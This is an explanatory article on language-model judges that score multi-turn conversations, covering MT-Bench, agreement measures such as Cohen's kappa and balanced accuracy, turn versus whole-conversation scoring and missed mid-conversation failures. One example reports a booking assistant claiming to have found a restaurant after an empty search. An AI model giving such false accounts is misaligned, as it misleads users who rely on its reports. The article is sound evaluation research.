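# Automated judges that score whole multi-turn conversations: biases and agreement with human raters

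## How a language model rates a conversation, and how agreement with people is measured

An automated judge is a large language model that rates the output of an AI system, often a chatbot built on a similar model. Developers either write instructions for a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 or Claude, or train a model specially for the task, then use it to grade thousands of replies or whole conversations. This is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer, which shows little about the quality of an open-ended reply because a good reply can be worded in many ways. People can assess such replies, but they are slow and cost money. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid their human raters $20 for every 20 questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the study that did most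 to establish the practice of using LLMs as judges.

A judge is useful only to the extent that its ratings match those careful people would give. Whole conversations add a difficulty, because a reply can be correct by itself but wrong given something the user wrote earlier.

### What goes into the judge and what comes out

In an invented example, a user wants lunch ideas for an office kitchen and says in the first message that it has a microwave but no oven. The assistant suggests stuffed potatoes for Monday, cooked in the microwave. In the next two messages, the user asks for a shopping list and a substitute for the tuna, and the assistant provides the list and suggests beans. In the fourth message, the user asks for a Thursday lunch, and the assistant gives a recipe for peppers roasted in an oven for forty minutes at 200 degrees. The recipe is clear, complete and correct, but it is useless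 in this kitchen, and only a reader who remembers the first message can tell.

A user message and the reply to it make one turn, so this conversation has four. The judge receives the full transcript, with each message labelled to show who wrote it, and a written rubric. The rubric contains the criteria ("Does the assistant respect every condition the user has set?") and a scale, say from 1 to 5, with a line on what each number means. The judge returns a few sentences of reasons and then a score in a fixed format, so that a program can extract the number. A sound judge would point out that the fourth reply calls for an oven and give a 2. A judge that overlooks the first message might instead praise the assistant as friendly and well organised and give a 5, and the mistake would not show in the form of the output.

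Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, put the same arrangement into a general formula:

(Y, E, F) = E(T, C, X, R)

The evaluation function E, on the right, takes the type of evaluation T, the criteria C, the item X and, optionally, a reference answer R. Its outputs, on the left, are the result Y, an explanation (also written E) and feedback F on how to improve the item. In the lunch example, X is the transcript and C is the rubric. There is no R, as is usually the case for open conversation, because nobody has written down the ideal exchange.

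In pointwise judging, the judge rates one conversation by itself. In pairwise judging, it sees two conversations, typically with the same user messages but replies from different assistants, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise judging can detect small differences that a rating scale would obscure, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. Pointwise judging avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to be less stable, since absolute scores are likely to shift more than preferences when the judge model changes.

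Li and colleagues point out that scoring answers individually and comparing them in pairs often give results that cannot be substituted for each other. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 but not prefer the first when it sees them side by side. Pairwise preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

### MT-Bench and the choice of a single prompt

The current form of multi-turn judging began with MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. It has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. One question first asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the assistant to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The researchers wrote both turns in advance, so the second stays the same whatever the assistant replies to the first. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li,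 Shen and colleagues, 2025) classes this as static evaluation, as opposed to interactive tasks, where a reply changes what the user writes next. MT-Bench can therefore test whether an assistant builds on its own earlier answer, but not whether it would have guided a real user to a useful result.

To compare two assistants over two turns, the judge reads two questions and four replies. The researchers tried both splitting the turns across two prompts and showing the complete conversations in a single prompt.

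Splitting the conversations across prompts led to mix-ups, and the paper describes one case. A user asks for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, then asks for a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and A wrote a plan for it. GPT-4, acting as the judge, misidentified the second example as the *Mona Lisa*, which was on Assistant B's list. It marked A down for answering the wrong question and ruled for B. The researchers concluded that the judge had trouble finding each assistant's earlier reply, so they put both full conversations in one prompt. They report far fewer such errors with this design but don't give an error rate for either design.

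MT-Bench produces turn-level scores (ratings of single replies) rather than a conversation-level score (one rating for the whole conversation). When the judge rates the second reply, the single prompt includes the earlier turn, but the judge is instructed to concentrate on the answer to the second question. A system's published MT-Bench score is the average of 160 turn-level scores on a scale from 1 to 10, one for each of the two turns in 80 questions.

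To compare GPT-4's verdicts with people's, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students, on replies from six models of the time. They ran each pairwise comparison twice, reversing the order of the assistants the second time, and counted it as a tie if GPT-4 changed its pick. They defined agreement as the chance that two raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

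| Who agrees with whom | Turn 1, ties included | Turn 1, ties dropped | Turn 2, ties included | Turn 2, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (pointwise) and a person | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

The well-known summary of this study, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time and as often as people agree with each other, is based on the columns without ties. Those columns omit more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4's pairwise verdicts and human votes, including every case in which GPT-4's verdict reversed when the order of the answers changed. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with people is three percentage points higher than people's agreement with each other on the first turn and one point lower on the second. With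 about 700 human-human comparisons per turn, gaps of that size could easily be chance. On the second turn, GPT-4's pointwise scores, which produce the published MT-Bench results, agree with people eight points less often than people agree with each other.

### One hundred conversations

MT-Bench reports raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters reach the same verdict. Raw agreement can be a poor guide for a developer who is looking for failures. Suppose people and an automated judge each mark the same 100 conversations as pass or fail. People fail 10 of them, and the judge fails 4, including 3 of those 10. They agree on 92 of the 100 conversations, but the judge misses 7 of the 10 failures that people found.

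| | People: fail | People: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: fail | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Judge: pass | 7 | 89 | 96 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The verdicts match in 3 + 89 = 92 conversations, so raw agreement is 92%. Failures are rare and both sides pass nearly every conversation, so most of this agreement would be expected even if neither side had read the conversations.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement to expect by chance, the formula is

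κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The totals in the table give the agreement expected by chance. If the judge assigned its 4 fails at random, it and the human raters would both fail a conversation in 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004 of cases and both pass it in 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864, so pₑ = 0.868. Then κ = (0.92 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) = 0.052 / 0.132, or about 0.39, which means the judge's agreement with the human raters is 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

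Recall of failures is simpler. People confirmed 10 failures and the judge reported 3 of them, which is 30%.

| What a developer may want to know | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the judge and the people reach the same verdict? | Raw agreement | 92% |
| How far is that above chance, given how often each side fails a conversation? | κ | 0.39 |
| What share of the real failures does the judge report? | Recall of failures | 30% |
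| When the judge reports a failure, how often do people confirm it? | Precision | 75% |

A judge that passed every conversation would score 90% on raw agreement, two points less than this one, but its κ would be 0 and its recall 0%. Recall also needs to be reported with a measure of false alarms, because a judge that failed every conversation would reach 100% recall.

κ is the usual remedy for inflated agreement, but its value depends heavily on how common failures are. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give a clean demonstration from veterinary medicine. Two examiners graded the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding and agreed on 53, or 88%. Nearly all the dogs were fit, and κ came out at 0.18. The researchers then altered the data so that fit and unfit eyes were about equally common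 and left the number of disagreements at seven. κ rose to 0.77. On one popular verbal scale the first value counts as "slight" agreement, on two others as "poor", and Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs behind such labels somewhat arbitrary. For the same reason κ values do not compare reliably from one study to the next, a drawback that *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also lists. A κ of 0.4 on conversations that fail one time in ten may reflect a better judge than a κ of 0.5 on a set where half fail.

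In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue against choosing a judge by accuracy or κ. In one of their examples, two unnamed judges, A and B, look for safety violations in a set where 8.3% of the items contain one. Judge A finds 76% of the violations and Judge B finds 57%, but Judge B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and the higher κ (0.42 against 0.38, calculated from the published counts). Choosing by either measure would therefore select the judge that misses more violations.

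Their alternative is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that the judge catches and the share of good items that it passes. In the example of 100 conversations that is the average of 30% and 98.9%, or about 64%, where 50% is the level of guessing. The argument for it is arithmetical. Suppose the judge catches a share TPR of real failures and wrongly fails a share FPR of good conversations. If a share x of a chatbot's conversations really fail, the judge will report

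y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

and a true difference between two chatbots will shrink by the factor TPR − FPR. For the judge above that factor is 0.30 − 0.011, or about 0.29. If one chatbot fails 10 conversations in 100 and another fails 20, the judge will report about 4 and 7. A gap of ten has become a gap of three, which is easily lost in noise. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, Collot and colleagues found that balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked the competing systems 75% of the time, and plain accuracy 68%.

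Collot and colleagues argue against κ because it measures consistency between two raters, whereas a developer who has correct labels wants to measure correctness. This argument is persuasive where correct labels exist, but for many qualities of a conversation the label is one person's opinion, and consistency between raters may be all that anyone can measure. The problem with rare failures also arises mainly in pointwise judging. Pairwise verdicts divide roughly evenly between the two sides, and Collot and colleagues consider plain accuracy suitable for them.

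### Scores on a scale

When the judge gives a score from 1 to 5, ordinary κ treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted κ attaches a penalty to each disagreement according to its size:

κ (weighted) = 1 − (sum of penalties observed) / (sum of penalties expected by chance)

The penalty is the distance between the two scores under linear weights and the square of that distance under quadratic weights. With quadratic weights, scores of 4 and 5 get a penalty of 1, while scores of 1 and 5 get a penalty of 16. *NormasTCU* (2026), which studies how well models such as GPT-5 mini rate the relevance of Brazilian legal documents, uses quadratic weights.

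Correlation leaves the size of the scores aside and measures whether they rise and fall together. Pearson's r does this for the scores themselves. Rank correlation uses only their order: Spearman's ρ works from the difference between each item's two ranks, and Kendall's τ counts pairs. If C is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite order, then for n items without ties

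τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with people's without ever matching them. If people rate four conversations 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsh judge rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4, all the correlations are 1. Raw agreement is zero, quadratic weighted κ is 0.71, and ordinary κ is −0.23, which is worse than chance. This judge is perfect for finding the best of the four conversations, but its scores are a full point too low for someone who releases a chatbot when its average score reaches 4.

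Real judges can also correlate with human raters without agreeing with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models in two stages. In the first, 36 models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. In the second, which measured agreement using κ, only 27 of those 36 reached a human level. The other nine ranked the items much as people did but gave noticeably different scores.

### Single verdicts and the ranking of systems

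Many developers want to know which of several chatbots is best, so they average hundreds of verdicts and never look at the score of any one conversation. A judge can therefore be checked for its agreement with people on individual labels or on the ranking of the systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes this distinction for the evaluation of search engines.

A judge can agree well with people on individual verdicts but poorly on the ranking of systems, or the reverse. Random errors affect all systems alike and largely cancel out in an average, but errors that favour one system remain however many verdicts someone collects. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of agreement on 4,000 single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users put a request to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. Claude Haiku 4.5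 agreed only weakly with the individual votes, with a κ of 0.27, but its ranking of nine systems was close to the human one, with a τ of 0.89, or 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna had a κ of 0.05 and a τ of 0.17, or 15 pairs in the wrong order. A low κ against single votes therefore does not show whether a judge can rank systems, partly because one user's vote is itself a noisy measure of which reply was better.

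Judges and people agree on rankings more easily when the systems differ a great deal. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. A high τ across a mix of strong and weak systems therefore doesn't help a developer much in choosing between two versions that are almost equally good. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* treats it as an open question whether judges can detect small but meaningful differences among the best systems.

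### Human agreement as the yardstick

People disagree with each other about conversations, so researchers usually consider a judge good enough if it agrees with people about as well as they agree among themselves on the same data. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for instance, had six people check whether single replies broke a given rule. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, matched them in 86.7% of cases (κ = 0.71), while pairs of people matched each other in 88.9% (κ = 0.76). A κ of 0.71 would be low for the data in *Judge's Verdict*, where the human-human figure is 0.80, but high for *NormasTCU*, where pairs of people range from 0.55 to 0.73.

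Human-human agreement is an easier standard for a judge to meet than it looks, though, and Zheng and colleagues explain one reason in an appendix. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human-human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people and scores two thirds. It appears twice as consistent with people as they are with each other, but it has only sided with the majority. The researchers therefore also calculated a ceiling, which is how often the majority verdict agrees with an individual rater. With ties dropped, it was 90% on the first turn and 91% on the second. GPT-4's 85% is above the average agreement between two people but below that ceiling.

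Measured agreement also depends on which items go into the average. *Beyond correlation* (2024) grouped items by how much the human raters agreed on them, then compared judges with people within each group. Where people were divided, the judges looked as good as people. This is almost guaranteed, because if two people have given different answers, a third answer cannot agree with them any less than they agree with each other. Where people were nearly unanimous, they correlated much more strongly with each other than the judges did with them. An overall average can hide this gap. The recipe for a kitchen without an oven is a clear case, since hardly any careful reader would dispute the fault, so human disagreement cannot excuse a judge that misses it.

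Human verdicts can also change. When a rater's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's reasons. Raters found the reasons reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. They may have overlooked something the first time, or they may have been swayed by a fluent explanation. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities.

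## Scoring each turn, the whole conversation, or both

If a judge gives the oven recipe a high score, it may have overlooked the user's first message, or the message may not have been in its prompt. The score alone doesn't show which. A developer therefore has to decide how much of the conversation to include in each prompt and how many replies each score covers, and these choices limit what even a flawless judge could detect.

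The limits differ for turn-local and cross-turn failures. A reader can recognise a turn-local failure, such as a shopping list with the wrong total, from a single reply, but must compare two or more turns to recognise a cross-turn failure, such as the oven recipe.

### What the judge can and cannot see

In the simplest design, the judge reads one user message and its reply, and gives the reply a turn-level score. For the fourth turn of the lunch example, it would read the request for a Thursday lunch and the recipe for roasted peppers. It could detect a missing ingredient or an absurd cooking time, but not the problem with using an oven, because its prompt doesn't describe the kitchen. Many ordinary replies are also hard to rate this way. When the user asks to replace the tuna, beans are a good suggestion only if they suit the dish, which is in an earlier turn.

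Putting the earlier turns into the prompt removes this problem. The judge still rates one reply at a time, but it can check that reply against everything the user and the assistant have written so far. MT-Bench scores its second turns this way. However, the judge still can't see later turns. If the assistant opens by asking how many people will eat, the judge can't tell whether the question was useful, because that depends on what the assistant later does with the answer. And if the sixth reply contradicts the second, the judge first sees the contradiction at turn 6 and is likely to mark that turn down, even when the second reply was the wrong one.

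A judge can instead read the full transcript once and give the whole conversation a single score. It can then compare any two turns and consider how the conversation ended. It can take into account that the assistant corrected a mistake, or that a series of sensible replies never brought the user closer to a lunch plan. However, a developer cannot tell from a score of 3 which reply failed, or whether the judge found one serious fault or several small ones. The judge also decides how much each turn counts, and nobody can inspect that weighting. A message can even be in the prompt and have no effect on the score.

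In the remaining design, the judge writes a note on every turn and then gives an overall score. It can write all the notes in one call with the full transcript in view, or the developer can collect them in separate calls and pass them to a final one. The notes show where the judge found faults and make it harder for the judge to skip a turn. However, a final call that receives only the notes can miss a conflict between turns. For example, "Clear recipe, 40 minutes at 200 degrees" is an accurate note on the peppers, but if the note on turn 1 leaves out the missing oven, the final call can't detect the conflict. A final call that also reads the transcript can detect it, but may ignore the notes.

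### What the designs cost

Suppose a conversation has n turns of equal length. A judge that rates each reply alone reads n turn-lengths of text. With the history included, it reads one turn to rate the first reply, two to rate the second, and so on, which gives

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

A judge that scores each turn of a 20-turn conversation separately, rereading all the earlier turns each time, reads 210 turn-lengths, compared with 20 for one pass over the transcript. For n turns the ratio is (n + 1)/2, so it grows with the conversation. At 100 turns the judge would read 5,050 turn-lengths instead of 100.

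| Design | Calls | Turn-lengths read | For 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reply alone | n | n | 20 |
| Each reply with its history | n | n(n + 1)/2 | 210 |
| Full transcript, one score | 1 | n | 20 |
| Notes and overall score in one call | 1 | n | 20 |
| Notes in separate calls with history, then a final call on the transcript | n + 1 | n(n + 1)/2 + n | 230 |

These counts leave out the rubric, which every call repeats, and the notes, which the judge has to write and the final call may have to read. Scoring each criterion separately can also multiply the number of calls and the amount of text the judge reads. *TD-EVAL* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) rates each reply of a booking or shopping assistant on three criteria, with a separate prompt for each. A 20-turn conversation would take 60 calls and 630 turn-lengths, not counting the database records that the judge also reads.

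The difference in price is often smaller than the difference in the amount of text. Many providers charge less for a prompt that begins with text the model has recently processed, and when a judge rates successive replies with their history, each prompt can begin with most of the previous one. A developer can also limit the history to the last few turns. Limiting it to three turns reduces the total from 210 to 57, but the judge that rates the pepper recipe would read only turns 2 to 4 and miss the sentence about the oven.

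### From turn scores to a conversation score

A developer who scores turns usually still wants one number per conversation. If s₁ to sₙ are the turn-level scores, the common rules are:

Mean: S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Minimum: S = the lowest of s₁, …, sₙ

Weighted mean: S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Learned: S = f(s₁, …, sₙ, z)

In the weighted mean, each w is the importance of a turn. In the learned rule, z stands for other features of the conversation, such as its length or whether the user completed the task. The developer fits the function f to conversations that people have rated.

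If nine replies in a ten-turn conversation score 9 and the fifth scores 2, the mean is 8.3 and the minimum is 2. If all ten replies score 8, the mean and minimum are both 8, so the first conversation ranks higher by mean but lower by minimum.

| Rule | Nine 9s and a 2 at turn 5 | Ten 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.3 | 8 |
| Weighted mean, turn 5 counting five times | 6.5 | 8 |
| Minimum | 2 | 8 |

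The conversation with the failure has the higher mean. Ranking it higher may be right if the assistant misread a joke on turn 5, but is badly wrong if the assistant gave a dangerous dose of a medicine. No formula that receives only the scores can distinguish these two failures unless the judge gave them different scores.

The mean also becomes less sensitive to a single failure as the conversation gets longer. If one turn scores 2 and the rest score 9, the mean over n turns is 9 − 7/n, which is 5.5 for two turns and almost 8.9 for fifty. The minimum is more likely to be too low in longer conversations, because every additional turn gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly gives a 2 to one good reply in twenty, and these errors occur independently, a flawless conversation gets a minimum of 2 in 40% of cases when it has ten turns and 64% when it has twenty. The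 minimum also doesn't distinguish a conversation with one failed reply from one with six.

MT-Bench averages the scores for its two turns, which can hide where models differ. *Orca 2* (2023) reports that, with GPT-4 as the judge, WizardLM-13B scored 7.14 on first turns and 5.58 on second turns, an average of 6.36. Orca-2-13B scored 6.69 and 5.60, an average of 6.15. WizardLM-13B's lead comes entirely from the first turn. The two models are nearly level on the follow-up questions, which are the reason for having a multi-turn benchmark.

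In *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 scores every reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest score becomes the score of the dialogue. One of the reasons the paper gives is that a single failed reply can spoil a dialogue whose turns depend closely on each other. The benchmark has 1,388 dialogues with 4,208 turns, divided into 13 tasks such as recalling earlier details, holding to a correct answer when the user disputes it, and asking for clarification.

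The other reason given for using the minimum is how the benchmark supplies the history. At every turn, the model under test receives a history that GPT-4 wrote and human annotators screened, instead of its own earlier replies, and it produces only the next reply. A weak model can copy the pattern of the good replies in that history. An average would reward it for that, while the minimum scores it by its worst turn.

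The prepared history also prevents a mistake from affecting later turns, because a model that fails on turn 2 starts turn 3 from someone else's good answer. Taking the minimum score partly accounts for the damage the mistake would have done in a real conversation, though it does so whether or not the later turns depended on the failed one. The dialogues average about three turns. At the error rate assumed above, a flawless three-turn dialogue would wrongly receive a 2 in 14% of cases, so taking the minimum is much safer there than in a long chat. Bai and colleagues report 87% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts with their method.

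Weighting the turn scores can be a compromise between using their mean and using their minimum, but someone has to set the weights. The weights can depend on how important the user's request is, which requires judging every turn, or on the turn's position, though favouring late turns introduces its own bias.

Fitting the rule to human ratings avoids picking weights by hand. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) did this for voice assistants, with a model that predicts whether people will rate a conversation as good or bad. Using only combined turn-level features, the model reached an F1 score of 0.73 (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Adding features of the whole conversation raised the score to 0.81. The turn scores thus contained much of the information needed to predict the overall rating, but some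 of it was available only at the level of the conversation. A learned rule requires rated conversations, and it may not work for a different assistant or group of users.

### Turn scores and people's ratings of whole conversations

Most of the early evidence on this question comes from one group at the National University of Singapore, which began before language models became the usual judges. At that time, researchers scored replies with small trained metrics and combined the results. *DynaEval* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this practice on 124 conversations that people had rated as wholes, 84 between a person and a chatbot and 40 between two people. It combined the scores from each of three turn-level metrics (USR, BERT-RUBER and one based on the language model GPT-2) by mean, sum, maximum and product, but did not try the minimum.

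The mean of the USR scores did best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.288 with people's overall ratings. Combining the USR scores in other ways lowered the correlation to 0.212 for the product, 0.166 for the sum and 0.094 for the maximum. The best correlations for the other two metrics were 0.248 and 0.123. Human raters correlated with each other at 0.830.

The group's own metric represents the whole conversation as a graph, with messages as nodes and links that record who is speaking and in what order. The researchers trained it to tell real conversations from copies in which they had inserted a message from elsewhere or shuffled one speaker's messages. It reached 0.482, but S-DiCoh, an earlier model that also scores complete dialogues, reached only −0.073, so reading the whole conversation did not guarantee success.

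A year later, *FineD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation for why combined turn scores are weak. A turn-level metric treats a conversation as separate pairs of a reply and its context. It does not represent how the messages depend on one another, so it has difficulty with errors that become obvious only once the conversation is over. The paper cites an earlier comparison in which most metrics of this type correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 with human ratings of single replies, but below 0.2 with ratings of whole dialogues. Its own metric scores complete dialogues for coherence, likability and depth of topic. Combining the three scores gave a relative improvement of about 16% over the best existing metric, averaged over three sets of rated conversations.

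The explanation is plausible, but the 2021 figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. On the same data, USR correlated at only 0.137 with people's overall ratings of single replies, and the GPT-2 metric at −0.095. Turn scores this poor are unlikely to produce a good conversation score however they are combined. The experiment therefore shows that combining weak turn scores fails, but not whether combining good ones would work.

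Language models soon scored turns better. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, tested 30 models as judges of both single turns and whole dialogues, and reported GPT-4's results alongside them. GPT-4's two prompts were almost identical. The dialogue prompt contained a complete dialogue and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 of its coherence, engagingness, diversity, informativeness and overall quality. The turn prompt contained a reply with its context and asked for ratings of the reply's relevance, specificity, interestingness, understandability and overall quality.

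| GPT-4's correlation with people (Pearson's r) | Single replies | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.677 | 0.744 |
| Average over five criteria | 0.564 | 0.669 |

The table's columns use different texts, criteria and human raters, so they can't show whether GPT-4 rates conversations better than replies. On some of the single-reply data, the raters also agreed poorly with each other, which limits how well any judge can correlate with them. The right-hand column is based on one set of 125 conversations, the only dialogue-level data in the study with human ratings on these criteria. The researchers had GPT-4 produce the missing ratings for the other five sets. The table does show that a general-purpose model with a prompt of a few lines far outperformed the specially trained metrics of two years earlier.

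In the same study, the researchers deliberately damaged full conversations and counted how often the judge's score fell by more than a set margin. GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its coherence score in 73% of 200 conversations when they replaced messages, and in 53.5% when they shuffled the order. When a speaker contradicted an earlier statement, it lowered its engagingness score in only 7.5% of conversations. The rubric is partly responsible, because it had no criterion for consistency and the researchers used the engagingness rating instead. A judge that sees the full transcript may still miss a contradiction if the rubric doesn't cover consistency.

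Zhang and colleagues also compared the judge's overall score with the average of its scores for separate criteria. For whole dialogues, the average correlated better with the reference ratings for four of six judges. The gain was negligible for GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.709 against 0.707) and large for Chimera-13B, a small open model (0.680 against 0.563). GPT-4 supplied most of the reference ratings, so this is weak evidence about human opinion. It does suggest that a judge's overall score is not necessarily better than an average of its criterion scores, which matters for any design that collects notes first and then asks for a final score.

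### Single steps against the whole in recent judges

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) compares the two levels directly for newer judges, but it uses the work of research agents rather than chats. These AI systems plan, search for information and read sources over many steps before writing a report, with no user replying in between, so the results may only partly carry over to conversations.

The researchers took recorded runs and had a language model introduce one fault into one step, leaving everything else unchanged. Two annotators checked each pair of original and damaged runs, and their agreement was κ = 0.86. The judge then scored both versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original the higher score. In the whole-run condition, it read the complete record. In the single-step condition, it read the question, all the earlier steps and the step under review, which corresponds to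 judging a reply with its history. The table gives the share of faults in the agent's reasoning that each judge detected.

| Judge | Whole run, with rubric | Single step, with rubric | Whole run, no rubric | Single step, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 22.9% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 3.6% | 25.7% |

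Ties counted as misses, so these percentages can't be compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Qwen3-32B's zeros most likely mean that it gave both versions of nearly every run the same score. That is still a failure, because one bad step among many did not change the score. The pattern was similar when the judges rated the final reports, either whole or in sections. With a rubric, GPT-5.4 rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9%.

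However, the experiment gave the single-step judge a considerable advantage by showing it the damaged step directly. A developer with a real transcript does not know which step is damaged, so the judge would have to rate every step, at the cost worked out above. It would also give some sound steps low scores, and the developer would need a rule for combining the results. The detection rates therefore measure only how well a judge recognises a fault when shown the faulty step. Even then, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed more than 40% of the faults.

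Judging by step or section worked best for faults with a definite location, such as an important claim without enough evidence or a badly written passage. Judging the whole worked better for shallow reflection, where the agent sums up its findings without noticing what is missing, and for reports that drift away from the question. These faults may not be obvious in any single passage.

Single-step judging was also good at detecting stagnation, where an agent keeps repeating much the same search. This result does not fit a simple division between local and global faults, because no one can recognise a repetition from one step alone, which makes it a cross-turn failure by the definitions used here. The judge could detect it because the earlier steps were in its prompt. For chat, this suggests that a judge that sees the history can find many cross-turn failures, such as the oven recipe, provided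 it is rating the later of the conflicting turns. Drift is harder to detect, since each reply may be a reasonable response to the one before.

Developers can score both individual turns and the whole conversation. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) describes combining turn-level and dialogue-level signals as typical for assistants that carry out tasks, and cites TD-EVAL as an example. In TD-EVAL, Acikgoz and colleagues use GPT-4o to rate each reply given the preceding conversation, then to compare complete conversations in pairs.

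One of their examples shows how scoring only the final outcome can miss a false reply. A user asks for an expensive Caribbean restaurant in the centre of Cambridge. The database search returns nothing, but the assistant claims to have found one and offers to book a table. The user then asks for European food, and the assistant correctly reports three matches. The standard automatic metrics for this task measure only the final outcome and give the conversation 100%. GPT-4o, which had the empty search result in its prompt, gave the false reply an average of 1.33 out of 5.

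The judge is better at detecting faults than at explaining them. In another example, a shop assistant tells a customer that there are 12 kinds of T-shirt in stock when there are 10. GPT-4o criticised the number under all three criteria, but two of its explanations said that 10 shirts were listed and the third said 11. These explanations would lead a reader to the right turn, but a final judge that received them would also receive a wrong count.

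To test the method, nine people rated 90 conversations containing 490 turns, with one person rating each conversation. In an earlier round, about 90% of human ratings had been 4 or 5, which lowers Cohen's κ. The researchers therefore used measures less affected by skewed ratings, including Randolph's κ, which sets chance agreement at one in five for a five-point scale. GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters was 0.50 on single replies and 0.52 on whole conversations, meaning their scores were identical in about 60% and 62% of cases. Agreement among ten people who all rated the same five conversations was 0.54.

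On these figures, the judge was about equally good at both levels. But the conversation-level figure is hard to interpret, because the method produces a preference between two conversations and the paper does not explain how that preference was converted into a rating of a single conversation.

Turn scores and whole-conversation comparisons also remain separate in the final results. When GPT-4o compares conversations, its prompt includes the criteria but none of its earlier turn scores. The wins and losses are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. Seven assistants have both an average turn score and an Elo rating, and 5 of the 21 pairs switch order between the two rankings. Llama-3.1-405B falls from second to fifth, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rise from fourth and fifth to second and third. GPT-4o was the judge, so a preference for its own model family could explain part of the change.

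The middle of the Elo ranking is uncertain because the paper's table puts Mistral-Large fourth, while its text puts it second and gives different ratings throughout. Both versions rank Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and GPT-3.5 Turbo last, as do the turn scores for these seven models.

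## Failures in mid-conversation that judges miss

A judge given the whole of a conversation about lunch may score it 5 out of 5 even though one reply recommends a recipe that needs an oven the kitchen doesn't have. The judge may have missed the error. It may have detected the error, and even mentioned the oven in its reasons, but deducted nothing because the other three replies were good. Or the rubric may have covered only friendliness and clarity, which left nowhere to record the error. The developer sees the same score in each case, but has to improve the judge's error detection in the first, the weight it gives to one bad turn in the second, and the rubric in the third.

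### Unnoticed, underweighted or unrecorded

Most evidence of failures that judges miss comes from studies that compare judges' findings with people's. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had language models play both users and chatbots, then had ten annotators assess 600 of the dialogues in six languages. The judges they tested did not reliably detect a lack of empathy, poor common sense or irrelevant remarks. Models that reason before answering did better than those that don't, but were still significantly worse than people. The real gap may be wider, because GPT-4.1's labels guided the choice of dialogues, which made faults that GPT-4.1 overlooked less likely to be included.

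Judges also struggle with contradictions. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-4o handled facts and common sense well but struggled with repetition and self-contradiction. The common-sense result conflicts with *MEDAL*, which used other judges and dialogues. *SKG-Eval* also lists subtler failures across turns, such as when an assistant gives a new figure for a quantity it has already stated, writes that something "decreases" after writing that it "increases", or drops an agreed condition without mentioning it. Shil and Samui say existing evaluators get worse at finding such conflicts as conversations grow longer, but they are promoting a competing method, which stores each claim in a graph and checks new claims against old ones.

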